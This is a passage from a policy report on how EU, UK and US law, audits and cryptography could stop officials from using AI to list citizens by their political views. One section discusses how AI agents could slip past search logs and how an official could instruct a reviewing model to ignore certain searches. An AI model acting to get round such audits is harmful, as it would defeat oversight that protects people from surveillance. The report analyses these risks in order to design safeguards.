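Article 5 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 lists banned practices, and two of the bans, in force since February 2025, appear to cover a search for disfavoured views. One, on biometric categorisation, forbids AI systems that "categorise individually natural persons based on their biometric data" to infer their political opinions, religion, union membership and certain other traits. Biometric data comes from processing a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as a face or a voice. An office would therefore break this rule if it guessed teachers' politics from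 their staff photographs, but not if it guessed them from what they wrote, because the meaning of a text is not biometric data. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 make a similar distinction for emotion recognition, treating the way someone types as biometric but not the content of the text.

The other ban covers predicting whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on personality traits. It does not cover AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban would apply if police used a model to predict which opponents would sabotage the dam from only their opinions and habits. It would not apply if police used the model to find out who opposes the reservoir, because opposition is not a crime. The word "solely" also means that an official could avoid the ban by adding one other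 fact to the file.

A third ban, on "social scoring", might fit Marta's case better. It covers AI that classifies people over time by their social behaviour or inferred characteristics, if the resulting score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context. Losing a promotion because of forum posts and phone locations looks like such treatment. The governor's office would argue that a single search does not score people over time, and there is no settled case law on this point.

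Systems outside the bans can still count as "high-risk", which brings duties such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, writes that police analysis tools usually fall into this category, as does AI used to decide promotions. These duties make a search easier to trace but do not prohibit it. They were due to apply from August 2026, but in May negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for these uses. The same agreement added a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, but no ban on inferring opinions from text.

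The Act does not apply to AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption depends on the purpose, so it can also cover a private contractor working for an intelligence agency. But if police use the same system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use.

The GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive also exclude national security, though less completely. In 2020 the Court of Justice ruled that EU law still applies when a government orders phone and internet companies to hand over data for national security, and that governments may not demand everyone's data indiscriminately. If an agency intercepts data without involving a company, only national law and the European Convention on Human Rights apply.

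### The European Court of Human Rights

The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 countries, including Britain, and has no general exemption for national security. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights examined the British bulk interception that Edward Snowden had revealed. It held that bulk interception can be lawful, but that the intrusion grows as an agency moves from collecting messages to searching them, reading them and keeping the results. The court therefore required "end-to-end safeguards". A body independent of the government must authorise the interception at the outset, and independent bodies must supervise the operation and review it afterwards.

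The court also looks at whether national law clearly defines the following:

- the grounds for authorising bulk interception, and the circumstances in which the state may intercept a person's messages
- the procedures for authorising it and for selecting, examining and using the material
- the precautions for sharing material, and the limits on how long agencies may keep it

Britain's old law failed for three reasons. A minister rather than an independent body authorised the interception. Warrant applications did not state the categories of search terms. Analysts could use search terms linked to an identifiable person without prior internal approval.

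These requirements only partly cover a search by trait. The approval rule for individuals applies to a search for Marta's email address but not to a search for people who oppose a reservoir. The American rules on Section 702 queries have a similar gap. But the agency must disclose its categories of search terms when it applies for authorisation. An independent body should refuse a category honestly described as "opinions on public works", but it might approve the same search if the agency described the category as "threats to infrastructure".

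An earlier case gives people on a list more direct protection. John Catt, a peace campaigner in his nineties with no criminal record, found that British police had recorded his attendance at protests in a database on "domestic extremism". In 2019 the court ruled unanimously that keeping these records violated his right to private life. It said that data revealing political opinions deserves heightened protection, and criticised the lack of a clear time limit for keeping it. But it accepted that police had grounds to collect the information, because some of the protests had involved violence and disorder.

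The court also lets people challenge secret surveillance without proving that it affected them, if the law could apply to them and their country offers no effective remedy. In the United States, the *Clapper* case ended because the plaintiffs could not provide similar proof.

### Britain's bulk personal datasets

After leaving the EU, Britain kept the GDPR's main rules, including the special protection of political opinions, but the EU's AI Act does not apply to British authorities. Britain's intelligence agencies follow looser data protection rules, with a broad national security exemption. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 sets the main limits on their large collections of records.

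MI5, MI6 and GCHQ need a warrant from a minister to keep and examine a bulk personal dataset, which by the Act's definition mostly covers people of no interest to the agencies. A judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must approve the warrant. It must be necessary and proportionate for national security, for preventing or detecting serious crime, or for economic interests connected with national security. It also lists the operational purposes for which analysts may examine the data.

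A "class" warrant covers a whole category of datasets, such as travel records. If a substantial part of a dataset is sensitive data, which includes political opinions, the agency needs a specific warrant for that dataset. A collection of petition signatures would presumably need a specific warrant, so a minister and a commissioner would have to consider it separately. But they do not approve each later search, and an analyst may search by trait if the search is necessary and proportionate for one of the listed purposes.

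Under the Act, a dataset's connection with trade union activity in Britain is not enough "of itself" to make a warrant necessary. The Act has no equivalent provision for opposition to a reservoir, for example. MI5's founding statute gives it the task of protecting the country from actions intended to undermine parliamentary democracy by "political, industrial or violent means". A lawful campaign would rarely meet that description, but an official could cite the word "political" to argue that it did.

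In 2024 Parliament created a lighter regime for datasets in which people have "low or no" reasonable expectation of privacy. Whether a dataset qualifies depends on the nature of the data, how far people have made it public, and how widely it is known and used. The head of an agency, or an official acting for them, can authorise such a dataset for any of the agency's functions without a minister's warrant. A judicial commissioner must approve the authorisation, unless the dataset belongs to a category that a commissioner has already approved.

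The government argued that agencies should not need the same warrant for a public encyclopedia as for bank records, and that the old procedure kept them from using material that any company could download, including to train AI. That is reasonable for encyclopedias. Public forum posts are a harder case, because each one may be barely private, but an LLM can combine thousands of them into a record of someone's politics. The statutory test applies to the dataset an agency holds and does not expressly cover what a model could infer from it.

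### Which rules would stop a search that US law permits?

The GDPR and its British version make the largest difference. They would forbid the governor's office from compiling its list of teachers, whether it bought the data, copied it from a public forum or already had it. Unlike the US Privacy Act, they bind regional governments as well as national ones and protect people of any nationality. Marta could also ask the office for a copy of her data, although it might refuse or hide the list.

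The German judgment would stop police from running an open-ended search for opinions through their stored records unless there was an identifiable danger. The Fourth Amendment would usually not prevent such a search if the police had obtained the records lawfully. The Catt ruling could also force police to delete a protester's file that the 1996 ruling in Washington would let an agency keep.

The AI Act's bans would add little protection, because those on biometrics and crime prediction do not cover a model that reads posts to find lawful opponents. European rules on bulk interception and British rules on bulk datasets do not prohibit searching by trait either. They require an agency to cite national security or another permitted reason, and an independent person to approve the collection or the dataset. For example, a search for everyone who opposes a reservoir should be refused if the agency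 states its purpose honestly. But if the agency says it is looking for foreign-backed saboteurs among the opponents, it could get approval in Britain and end up with much the same list.

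## Do purpose limits, access controls and audits still work when an AI does the searching?

Courts and regulators usually learn of a search long after it happened, if at all. Until then, the agency has to make its own staff obey a law against searching for opinions. Agencies do this mainly by controlling who may search a database, for what purpose and with whose approval.

### The controls on an ordinary database

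Suppose the governor's office keeps its records in an ordinary database, and a payroll clerk looks up Marta Lind. The clerk first states a purpose, such as correcting her tax code. The database uses role-based access, which grants permissions by job, so the clerk can see Marta's salary but not her phone locations. To open her medical file, the clerk would need a supervisor's approval. Every lookup is recorded in an audit log, and some weeks later an auditor reads part of the log and asks the clerk to explain anything odd. A clerk who gave a false purpose to check on a former wife may be warned, lose access or be fired.

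Purpose limits, access controls and audits depend on one another. A clerk can lie about the purpose of a search, but an auditor can check the stated purpose against the payroll. Role-based access doesn't stop a clerk from misusing records that the job requires, and logs don't deter staff who know that no one reads them.

These safeguards also work one person at a time. Each lookup has one reason and leaves one line in the log, so an official who checks on 5,000 teachers leaves 5,000 lines. An AI can examine all 5,000 teachers in answer to a single question.

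### The FBI's searches for Americans

The FBI's searches of messages collected under Section 702 are the best-documented test of such controls. An agent may search these messages only to find foreign intelligence, must have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and must avoid retrieving other material unnecessarily. From about 2016, Justice Department reviewers found more and more searches that broke this rule, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). Many of the agents had fundamentally misunderstood the rule. The problem was worst with the "batch job" tool, which runs many search terms at once, so one mistake could produce many improper searches.

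In 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves the programme's rules, held that the FBI's practice violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The FBI then made agents record a reason for each search about an American, but let them pick it from a ready-made list. In 2022, according to Just Security, the court called the violations "persistent and widespread". Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) reports that the FBI admitted agents had searched for people arrested in the racial justice protests of 2020 and people involved in the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021.

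One batch job covered 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst said the campaign was a target of foreign influence, but the Justice Department found that only eight of the search terms were linked closely enough to foreign influence to justify the search. Although the job searched for each donor by name, it was close to a search by trait, because what the donors had in common was their support for a candidate.

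The FBI tightened its rules between 2021 and 2023, and in April 2024 Congress wrote most of them into law and added others. The table combines the Inspector General's account with a summary by The Volokh Conspiracy.

| Control | The FBI's rules for a search about an American |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The agent writes the reason in free text before searching. Searching solely for evidence of a crime is forbidden, with narrow exceptions. |
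| Access | Agents train every year, and the system leaves out Section 702 data unless they ask for it. |
| Approval | An FBI lawyer approves the search, except when there is a threat to life. The deputy director approves searches about politicians, political organisations and the news media. |
| Logging | The system records every search term that identifies an American. |
| Review | The Justice Department audits every such search within 180 days. |
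| Penalties | Repeated negligence can cost agents their access. The bonuses and promotions of field office leaders depend partly on their office's record. |

The number of searches dropped sharply. The Associated Press' *Report finds big drop in FBI’s use of intelligence database* (2025) gives the 2022 total as nearly 120,000, consistent with the usually cited figure of 119,383. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies, gives totals of 57,094 for 2023, 5,518 for 2024 and 7,413 for 2025, with each year ending in November. An FBI letter to two senators, obtained by Nextgov/FCW, gives the same figures for 2024 and 2025.

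These totals count different search terms, not searches or people. An email address counts once even if ten agents search for it, and one person with a phone number, a passport and two email addresses can count four times. Only 28 percent of the searches returned any Section 702 information in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before, according to the FBI's letter.

Agents also seem to have made fewer mistakes. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) reports that 0.9 percent of the 19,364 searches reviewed in 17 field divisions failed the legal standard, compared with 4.2 percent in the reviews the court had summarised in April 2024. Results varied by office, and in one division 46 of 396 searches failed. For searches about Americans, Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025)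 reports a compliance rate of 98.6 percent, and a government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), gives 98.9 percent. The Inspector General found that most of the remaining errors were administrative, such as typing mistakes.

This is fairly good evidence that approval, written reasons and full audits can change how an agency behaves. The Inspector General was more cautious, because the review covered only the first year under the new law and the FBI had a long history of violations. Several officials also worried that the controls were leading agents to avoid searches they ought to run, and that they could miss a serious threat.

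### A filter that nobody counted

All these figures leave out searches that the FBI did not treat as searches. According to another Just Security article, the Justice Department "became aware" in August 2024 of a filter in one of the FBI's systems. An agent could open a case, see a list of everyone who had been in contact with the foreign targets, and pick a name to read that person's messages. When agents used a drop-down menu, the list also showed how often each person appeared.

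The Justice Department concluded that choosing a person from the filter's list was a new search, with that person's account as the search term. It rejected the view that the filter only sorted messages the agent had already retrieved. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025.

According to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), agents who used the filter to read Americans' messages had not written down a reason or obtained approval, and nobody had counted or audited the searches. The Justice Department told the court that it had no historical data for checking whether the searches were proper. The true total for 2024 may therefore never be known. In testimony to Congress, the Brennan Center's Elizabeth Goitein (2026) concluded that the rate of violations is also unknown. The 98.6 percent figure covers only searches that the FBI had labelled as being about Americans.

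The problem apparently continued. In a still-secret ruling of March 17, 2026, the court objected to tools that agencies had built to help analysts process messages, according to a *New York Times* report quoted by The American Prospect (2026). The Brennan Center, relying on press accounts, says the FBI had been using a second, similar filter and the NSA and CIA had comparable tools. If so, the totals for 2025 are also incomplete.

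As far as is publicly known, no language model was involved. But if analysts searched the same database through a chat window, each follow-up would raise the same question, since an agency could describe it as sorting earlier results.

### Three rules that language models may weaken

Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center argued in Just Security in July 2026 that LLMs undermine three of the rules that protect Americans whose information is in foreign intelligence data: limits on how long agencies keep messages, the masking of names, and restrictions on searching.

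*Retention.* Messages that nobody has reviewed can usually be kept for only five years. A senior official can extend that limit by determining in writing that a message serves an authorised intelligence need. Patel expects models to write these justifications in enormous numbers, and analysts to keep more material in case a model later finds a connection in it. At one minute each, an official could sign about 480 justifications in a working day and would need most of a year to sign 100,000, so an official under pressure would probably sign them in bulk.

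The FBI's record shows that automation can defeat a deletion rule even without an LLM. In one system, automatic alerts marked messages, and the deletion software could treat any marked message as reviewed and keep it. The FBI could not tell afterwards which markings had come from the alerts. A coding error in a 2020 update also stopped the deletion of emails and chats without attachments, and the FBI improperly kept more than 72 million items from several kinds of surveillance. These were accidents, and the court thought one of the marking faults, which affected messages that looked empty, had probably done little harm. Patel describes something officials would do on purpose. A rule forbidding models to draft the justifications could prevent it.

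Deletion rules face a harder problem with what a model has already written. If a model summarises Marta's politics in the first year, deleting her messages in the fifth year leaves the summary in place, unless the rule also covers everything derived from them. An agency that wanted to keep less could also use a model to find irrelevant messages and delete them early. AI makes it easier both to retain information and to delete it, and at present the agency chooses which to do.

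When an intelligence report mentions an American, the agency usually masks the name by replacing it with a label such as "USP1". A reader who wants the name has to request it and show a need to know, and the agency records the request and the decision. Patel argues that a model given a set of reports can work out who USP1 is without anyone requesting the name.

Experiments on other kinds of text support this up to a point. In Wen and Li's test, AI agents still identified most of the same interviewees after the names were masked. But those interviews were full of personal detail, while an intelligence report may contain one sentence about the American. A company hit by a foreign cyberattack can also be a "U.S. person", and guessing its name does less harm than exposing a private citizen. ODNI reports that the NSA unmasked 24,487 identities at other agencies' request in 2025, nearly twice as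 many as the year before, and attributes the increase to a single report on attempts to break into critical infrastructure.

Human readers have always been able to guess the name behind a label such as "USP1", but a model can do this for every report in the archive. A formal request returns the real name, whereas a model may confidently give the wrong one, which could lead an agency to investigate somebody the report never mentioned. An agency could log the question "Who is USP1?", but a model may include the name in its answer when the analyst has asked about something else.

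The strictest rules on querying apply when an analyst enters a term that identifies an American, but a search by trait doesn't require such a term. A model can also devise and run its own search terms. Patel concludes that a model can get around the limits on accessing particular Americans' messages by reading all Americans' messages.

Her argument is strongest on enforcement. Every search of raw Section 702 data for intelligence purposes must meet the legal standard, whether or not it names an American. A request for "everyone who opposes the reservoir" would fail because the analyst has no specific facts pointing to foreign intelligence. But the lawyer's approval, the written reason and the audit of every search apply only to searches with an American's identifier. The FBI's internal auditors check a sample of the rest, so an improper search by trait would have a good chance of escaping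 notice.

The dispute over the filter suggests a partial remedy. If choosing an American from a list counts as a search for that person, it should also count when an AI agent chooses one and opens the messages. The agent would then have to stop and get approval. But by then it may already have read enough to tell the analyst who is on the list.

The NSA's experience suggests that agencies will resist such interruptions. One of its systems automatically searched Section 702 data using identifiers from another surveillance programme, and nobody confirmed that each search met the standard. When the court told the government to consider suspending these searches, the government replied that a suspension "would significantly degrade" the NSA's intelligence reporting. It later maintained that the searches were lawful, but the court was not fully persuaded and asked for more information.

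It is unknown how far the agencies already use LLMs on this data. Patel notes that Congress has not addressed the subject and that any decisions the court has made about it remain classified.

### Controls designed for AI

When an AI agent does the searching, the log has to record more than it does now: the analyst's question, each search the agent runs, every record it reads and the answer it gives, all linked to one person and one stated reason. The answer should be logged because a model may respond differently if an auditor asks the same question a month later. Storage is a minor cost. At 100 bytes per entry, a list of a million records read would take up 100 megabytes, about as much as a few dozen phone photos.

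Such a log is itself dangerous, because it would contain the list of 140 teachers that the law was meant to prevent. It would need its own access limits and protection against tampering. It also shouldn't depend on analysts to label their searches correctly. In one quarterly report, the FBI declared 2,275 searches about Americans, but reviewers found 56 others that agents had wrongly recorded as not being about Americans. An analyst who asks an open question cannot label it, because nobody knows yet whom the search will return.

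A second control is to *block searches by opinion* before they run. Software can easily refuse the question "Which teachers oppose the reservoir?", but the official can then ask who might obstruct the works, or paste in a hostile forum post and ask for similar ones. A filter strict enough to stop these searches would also hinder an investigator looking for members of a violent group who have discussed sabotage.

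Checking the search results as well as the query may help. The system could withhold any list of names until the model states what each person did, and reject entries that cite only a belief. But a model can describe an opinion as conduct, for example by writing that someone "attended a meeting of opponents". A reviewer could also repeat the search for the opposite cause.

The FBI's existing list of sensitive searches would not protect Marta, a chemistry teacher, because it covers only officials, candidates, the news media, and political and religious organisations and their prominent members. The FBI used to require a lawyer's approval for searches with an academic connection, but dropped this requirement after the 2024 law left it out.

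*Approval by a second person* has the best evidence behind it, because the FBI uses it for batch jobs, which resemble AI searches in letting one action reach many people. In 2022 the FBI ran about 50 approved batch jobs in a typical quarter. After it extended the approval rule to all batch jobs in September 2023, the number stayed at seven or fewer through November 2024. Reviewers found no large improper batch job in 2023. ODNI still counts 3,486 approved searches through batch jobs in 2025, but someone now has to justify each job to a lawyer.

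For an AI search, the approver would need to know which records the model will read and how many names it may return, and should see any question the analyst adds after the first results. Approval takes time, which matters in an emergency. Approvers can also become careless, especially if they handle dozens of requests a day from colleagues they know. In 2022 and 2023, some agents ran sensitive searches without approval, mostly because they had misunderstood which searches needed it.

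Independent reviewers should see the model's answers as well as the questions. An official can write "threats to public works" as the reason for a search, and only the answer will show that the model returned a list of teachers with their views on the governor. Agencies can legitimately object that this gives more people access to private data. Reviewers also need access to the systems themselves. The Justice Department's staff could not have found the FBI's filter by reading the log, because the log did not include the filter's searches.

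Most surveillance gets much less scrutiny than Section 702 does. The FBI can open an "assessment", its lowest level of inquiry, without evidence of a crime. It relies on staff to report their own violations in assessments, according to Congress's audit office, GAO (2026). The FBI told GAO that self-reporting probably undercounts violations. The Justice Department audits a sample of national security assessments in each field office about once every four years.

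### How many searches should an auditor read?

An auditor without time to read every entry can check a random sample. Suppose that 10 of the FBI's 7,413 searches in 2025 were improper and an auditor reads a random 10 percent. Each improper search has a 90 percent chance of escaping, so the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

On average, the auditor finds one of the ten. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, the auditor would need to read about 26 percent of the log, or 1,900 searches. This example is hypothetical, because the Justice Department was auditing all the recorded searches about Americans in that period.

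Auditing a sample of log entries works well against mass searches by name. An official who looks up 5,000 teachers one at a time leaves 5,000 improper entries, and a 10 percent sample is practically certain to include some of them. If the official asks an AI agent to read the records of a million people, there may be only one improper entry, and a 10 percent sample will miss it nine times out of ten, even though the search covers far more people.

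The compliance rate becomes misleading in the same way. If one of the 7,413 searches screened a million people for their opinions and the rest followed the rules, the agency could truthfully report 99.99 percent compliance.

Auditors could address this by sampling the records read instead of the questions asked. If each of the 7,412 proper searches reads 20 records, they produce about 148,000 log entries, while the improper search produces a million. An entry picked at random then has an 87 percent chance of coming from the improper search, and a sample of ten will almost certainly include at least one such entry. Financial auditors do something similar when they give large payments a greater chance of selection than small ones.

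This stops working if every search reads many records. An embedding search compares the question with the whole collection, even when the analyst only wants one engineer's phone number. A log of every comparison would make all searches look equally large, while a log of only the documents opened might show 140 records for the reservoir search. Auditors would have to read the question and check how many people the system compared and how many it returned.

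One person could read all 7,413 questions in less than a year, since at ten minutes each they would take about 1,240 hours. Checking the agents' steps would take much longer. If each question leads to 200 steps, there are nearly 1.5 million to check, which at one minute each would occupy twelve people for a year.

That is the case for using *AI to review the log*. Suppose 100 of the 1.5 million steps are improper, and the reviewing model catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Human reviewers would receive about 15,000 flags, nearly all of them false. Checking them at five minutes each would take about 1,250 hours, which one person could do in a year. If a person checks the flags before anyone is punished, a list of suspicious log entries does little harm even when most of it is wrong, unlike a list of suspected opponents.

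But the ten missed steps might include the worst one. A well-written reason can mislead a reviewing model, and if the same kind of model did the search, both may miss the same things. The agency also controls the reviewing model's instructions. An official who wanted to hide a search could tell the model to ignore anything labelled as protection of public works, so the people who set those instructions need to be independent of the people who search.

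### When the leadership orders the search

All these controls help superiors catch subordinates who break the rules, but they are much weaker when the superiors order the search themselves. If the governor wants the list of teachers, an aide writes "security of the reservoir project" as the purpose and the chief of staff approves the search. The log is complete, and an auditor who works for the governor finds nothing wrong.

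To keep politics out of the FBI's approvals, the 2024 law bars political appointees from approving sensitive searches and batch jobs. But the FBI says its director is its only political appointee. The deputy director, who must approve searches about candidates and journalists, counts as a career official. Dan Bongino, who held the post in 2025, had been a conservative commentator and was not a career FBI employee when appointed. The Inspector General found no violation of the ban, and there is no evidence that Bongino approved an improper search. Still, the ban depends on a job classification that is weak evidence of someone's independence.

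The FBI's internal auditors have lost status. Their office has always been short of staff, with more than a dozen posts vacant. In March 2025 the FBI told them it would fold the office into another division and abolish the job of the office's head, who resigned the next month. The Justice Department's lawyers do the more expert review, but they answer to the attorney general. Their legal duty to audit every search about an American ended in April 2026. They could continue voluntarily unless their superiors told them to stop.

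Inspectors general are more independent, but the president can remove them. President Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025. He did not dismiss the Justice Department's inspector general, whose office published its review of the FBI's searches nine months later.

That same month, Trump removed the three Democratic members of PCLOB, the privacy oversight board, leaving it without a quorum. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) describes the board as "gutted" and unable to issue new critical reports. This is slightly overstated, because PCLOB published a report on Section 702 in 2026. But in 2023, when the three Democrats formed its majority, the board found that the agencies had not shown searches about Americans to be nearly as valuable as the programme as a whole. The 2026 report, issued after that majority had been removed, is compatible with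 this finding but emphasised that the searches still had significant value.

The president can also dismiss at will the Director of National Intelligence, whose office helps review the FBI's searches. Trump named Bill Pulte as acting director in June 2026. In an article on Techdirt's *section 702* page, Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the appointment highly politicised and noted that the law requires the director to have extensive national security expertise. By October, Jay Clayton held the post.

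The surveillance court is harder to pressure, because its members are federal judges whom the president cannot dismiss. It ordered the government to report further on its investigation of the FBI's filter, and the FBI later switched the filter off at the Justice Department's direction. But the court relies largely on the Justice Department to learn what the agencies are doing, and it has no say over data they buy or collect under Executive Order 12333. In March 2026 it objected to the newer filters but approved another year of surveillance.

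The public cannot read that ruling. Senator Ron Wyden (2026) told colleagues in June that it describes "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights. He said the Senate Intelligence Committee's chairman and vice chairman had asked the administration to release it by May 15, and the administration had refused. He could describe the findings only in a classified letter, which other senators had to read in a secure room.

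The government's own 180-day deadline for reviewing such rulings for publication passed on September 13, according to VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded an explanation by November 6. Laperruque (2026) argues in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that the administration is breaking the law by withholding the ruling. EPIC sued on November 24 for its release.

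The FBI has also been slow to release its own records. When the Cato Institute (2026) requested documents on surveillance violations, the bureau offered a first instalment of 128 pages in August, two months after Section 702 was due to expire. Congress was therefore debating the law's renewal before outsiders could see much of the evidence on whether its safeguards worked.

Checking a search ordered from the top would require an overseer outside the executive branch, with direct access to the logs and the power to publish findings. Congress could give that job to the surveillance court or to GAO, which already reports to it. Either would need technical staff who could examine the agency's search tools as well as its logs, because even perfect logs of the disclosed tools would not show searches made with an undisclosed one.

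## Can systems be built so that such a search is impossible?

An overseer can object to a search for disfavoured views only after learning of it. Engineers can instead try to build systems that cannot run the search, even if the governor orders it. Several measures can each block one of the steps that led to Marta Lind, but none makes the search impossible for all her records.

### Collecting less

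The surest protection is for nobody to hold the data. For example, Google's decision to move location history onto users' own devices made geofence warrants largely obsolete. Resch's *Beyond Geofence Warrants* dates the announcement to December 2023 and explains that Google cannot read the encrypted copies. The redesign did more to stop such searches than ten years of litigation, but it covered only Google's records. A weather app on Marta's phone could still send her location to a broker.

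A company that needs data only for a while can delete it soon afterwards. If the broker had kept locations for 30 days instead of a year, the governor's office could have placed Marta's phone at last week's meeting but not at one in the spring. The company has to delete the data before anyone requests it, because later rules seldom apply to existing copies. Alston and Carugati note in *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity* that neither the *Carpenter* ruling on phone locations nor the 2015 law against bulk collection of phone records removed the data agencies already held. Retention limits are common, but they depend on working software, and the FBI's software sometimes failed.

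*End-to-end encryption* lets people send messages through a company that cannot read them. The sender's phone scrambles each message, and only the recipient's phone has the key to unscramble it. According to *Security Is Not Enough* (Monteiro, 2026), WhatsApp and Signal also create a new key for each session and soon discard it, so someone who later steals a key cannot read old messages. Billions of people use this kind of encryption, which prevents an LLM from searching the content of intercepted messages.

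Encryption does not hide metadata, so a phone company or an app may still know that Marta exchanged eleven messages with the legal fund's organiser in the week before a public meeting. Encryption also protects messages only while they travel between the two phones. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) warns that if an AI assistant can read encrypted messages to do something useful, somebody could use the same access to track and target users.

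A government can also require software on the phone to check messages before encrypting them. In 2022, the European Commission proposed rules that would require online services to detect child sexual abuse material, partly by scanning messages on the phone. Aranha and Melissaris (2025), in *What is Cryptography Hiding from Itself?*, argue that such scanning turns encryption from a right to secrecy into a conditional privilege. Software that only recognises known images cannot detect opinions, but a language model on the phone could if someone changed its instructions.

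None of this protects Marta's posts on the public forum, which anybody could copy on the day she wrote them.

### Keeping records apart

An agency can make linking harder by keeping the payroll and the phone locations in separate databases and giving each person a different number in each. A clerk with access to both databases then has no common identifier to join them by. Hospitals and statistical offices often do something similar when they share data with researchers.

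Records can often identify a person even without an identifier. Lermen and colleagues cite research in which four points in space and time were enough to single out 95 percent of the people in a mobile phone dataset. Marta's home, her school, the village hall and her brother's flat would probably be enough to identify her. Officials can also give others access to a database that was supposed to stay separate. Alston and Carugati mention a lawsuit alleging that Oregon's state police let federal immigration authorities query state databases for years, despite a state law limiting such cooperation.

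Redaction gives free text even less protection, because AI agents can often identify a writer from the details that remain. An agency could remove those details too, but the text would soon become useless for its original purpose. Lermen and colleagues note that for structured data, such as film ratings, the only defence that generally worked was withholding the data. They think free text now calls for similar caution.

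### Matching names without revealing the rest

*Private set intersection* lets two parties find out which entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. Suppose a judge lets the police check whether two suspected saboteurs, Adler and Brandt, gave money to the legal fund. The fund has three donors: Brandt, Lind and Moser. If it handed over its list, the police would also learn about Lind and Moser.

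Instead, both sides turn names into numbers by the same public rule. Here Adler is 2, Brandt is 3, Lind is 5 and Moser is 7. Each side then locks its numbers by raising them to a secret power, dividing by 23 and keeping the remainder. The police use 3 as their secret power and the fund uses 5. For Brandt, the police calculate 3³ = 27, which leaves a remainder of 4, so the locked number is 4. The two sides exchange their locked numbers, and each adds its own lock to the numbers it receives.

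| Name | Whose list | After the owner's lock | After both locks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | Police | 8 | 16 |
| Brandt | Police | 4 | 12 |
| Brandt | Fund | 13 | 12 |
| Lind | Fund | 20 | 19 |
| Moser | Fund | 17 | 14 |

The order of the locks makes no difference, so Brandt comes out as 12 on both lists. The police learn that Brandt is a donor and that the fund has two other donors, who appear only as 19 and 14. With numbers this small, the police could guess the fund's secret power, but real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

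The police can use this to search for names they already have, but not to search by trait, because only identical entries match after locking. The sentence about the grandmother's orchard and the query "I oppose the reservoir" would become unrelated numbers, so a model would have no text to interpret.

The protection depends on somebody outside the police checking the list. If the police entered the names of all 5,000 teachers in the province, they could use the same calculation to search by trait, because it would return every teacher who had given to the fund.

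Technology companies use related methods, for example to warn customers about leaked passwords without seeing the passwords. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) proposes a version for police work. It starts from a real case in which the FBI obtained the numbers of about 150,000 phones that had been near at least one of three robbed banks. Only one phone had been at all three at the right times, and it belonged to one of the robbers. The rest belonged to bystanders.

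The researchers' system keeps the numbers encrypted throughout, and three agencies together decrypt only those that appear on all three lists. A test with 150,000 records took 10.5 minutes, compared with almost two hours for an earlier version.

The police in this case had no name to start from. They searched for a trait, being near three robberies, and the encrypted version does the same. If the lists came from three public meetings about the reservoir, the encrypted search would return the people who attended all three. A judge would therefore still have to ask what the lists represent.

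Segal and colleagues also designed a system for contact chaining, in which investigators start with a suspect's phone and follow its calls outwards. If everybody has 30 contacts, three steps can reach 27,000 people. A warrant in this system specifies the suspect's number, how many steps to take and how many contacts a phone may have before the search stops there. Without that last limit, a suspect who ordered a pizza would bring in all the pizzeria's other customers. The phone companies supply encrypted numbers, and the agencies are meant to decrypt only those that also appear on another list, such as the phones near a crime.

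The researchers tested this on data from a Slovak social network with 1.6 million users. A search that returned 27,338 encrypted numbers took 110 seconds. That is fast enough for an investigation, though a large phone company has far more customers.

Encryption alone does not rule out searching by meaning. *Encrypted Federated Search Using Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) describes a design for comparing criminal records across police databases while the records remain encrypted. The design measures similarity much as an embedding search does, so an agency could adapt it to look for opinions.

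Limiting a system to matching identifiers would protect Marta, but it also makes the system less useful, which an agency may dislike. In *Multiple Objectives of Lawful-Surveillance Protocols*, Feigenbaum and Ford report the objection that governments will not pay to prepare data for a single operation. They reply that agencies should start with a common task that researchers already know how to do privately.

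### Splitting the keys

An agency can also divide the power to decrypt its records among several institutions. Suppose the key is 58. One institution receives 71, another 23 and a third 64. The three numbers add up to 158, and the last two digits are the key. Any two institutions that combine their numbers still know nothing about the key, because the missing number could be anything from 0 to 99.

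Segal and colleagues use a related method, in which each agency adds and removes its own layer of encryption. They suggest three agencies, to match the three branches of government. If a search returns far more people than expected, any one of the agencies can make the result unreadable by deleting its temporary key.

One honest institution can therefore block a search, but the method fails if all of them cooperate. The researchers also assume that no phone company secretly helps an agency. In the governor's province, the keys might belong to the police, the ministry of works and a court whose president owes the job to the governor.

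The US government tried split keys in the 1990s with the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting phone calls. Two government bodies each held part of every chip's key, so together they could unlock a call for investigators. Both belonged to the executive branch, which made them weak checks on each other.

Monteiro describes later designs that spread the power more widely. In one, several custodians, such as courts and universities, must approve a request to unlock a phone. The police must then find randomly chosen "jurors" and get physical access to their devices. The designers admit this would not stop a police force that secretly coerced all the custodians.

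Another design deliberately makes decryption expensive. The state would first have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and then between $1,000 and $1 million to open each message. Even at the lowest price, opening one message from each of a million people would cost $1 billion. The state could still afford to read a suspected saboteur's messages, but searching everyone's would no longer be cheap.

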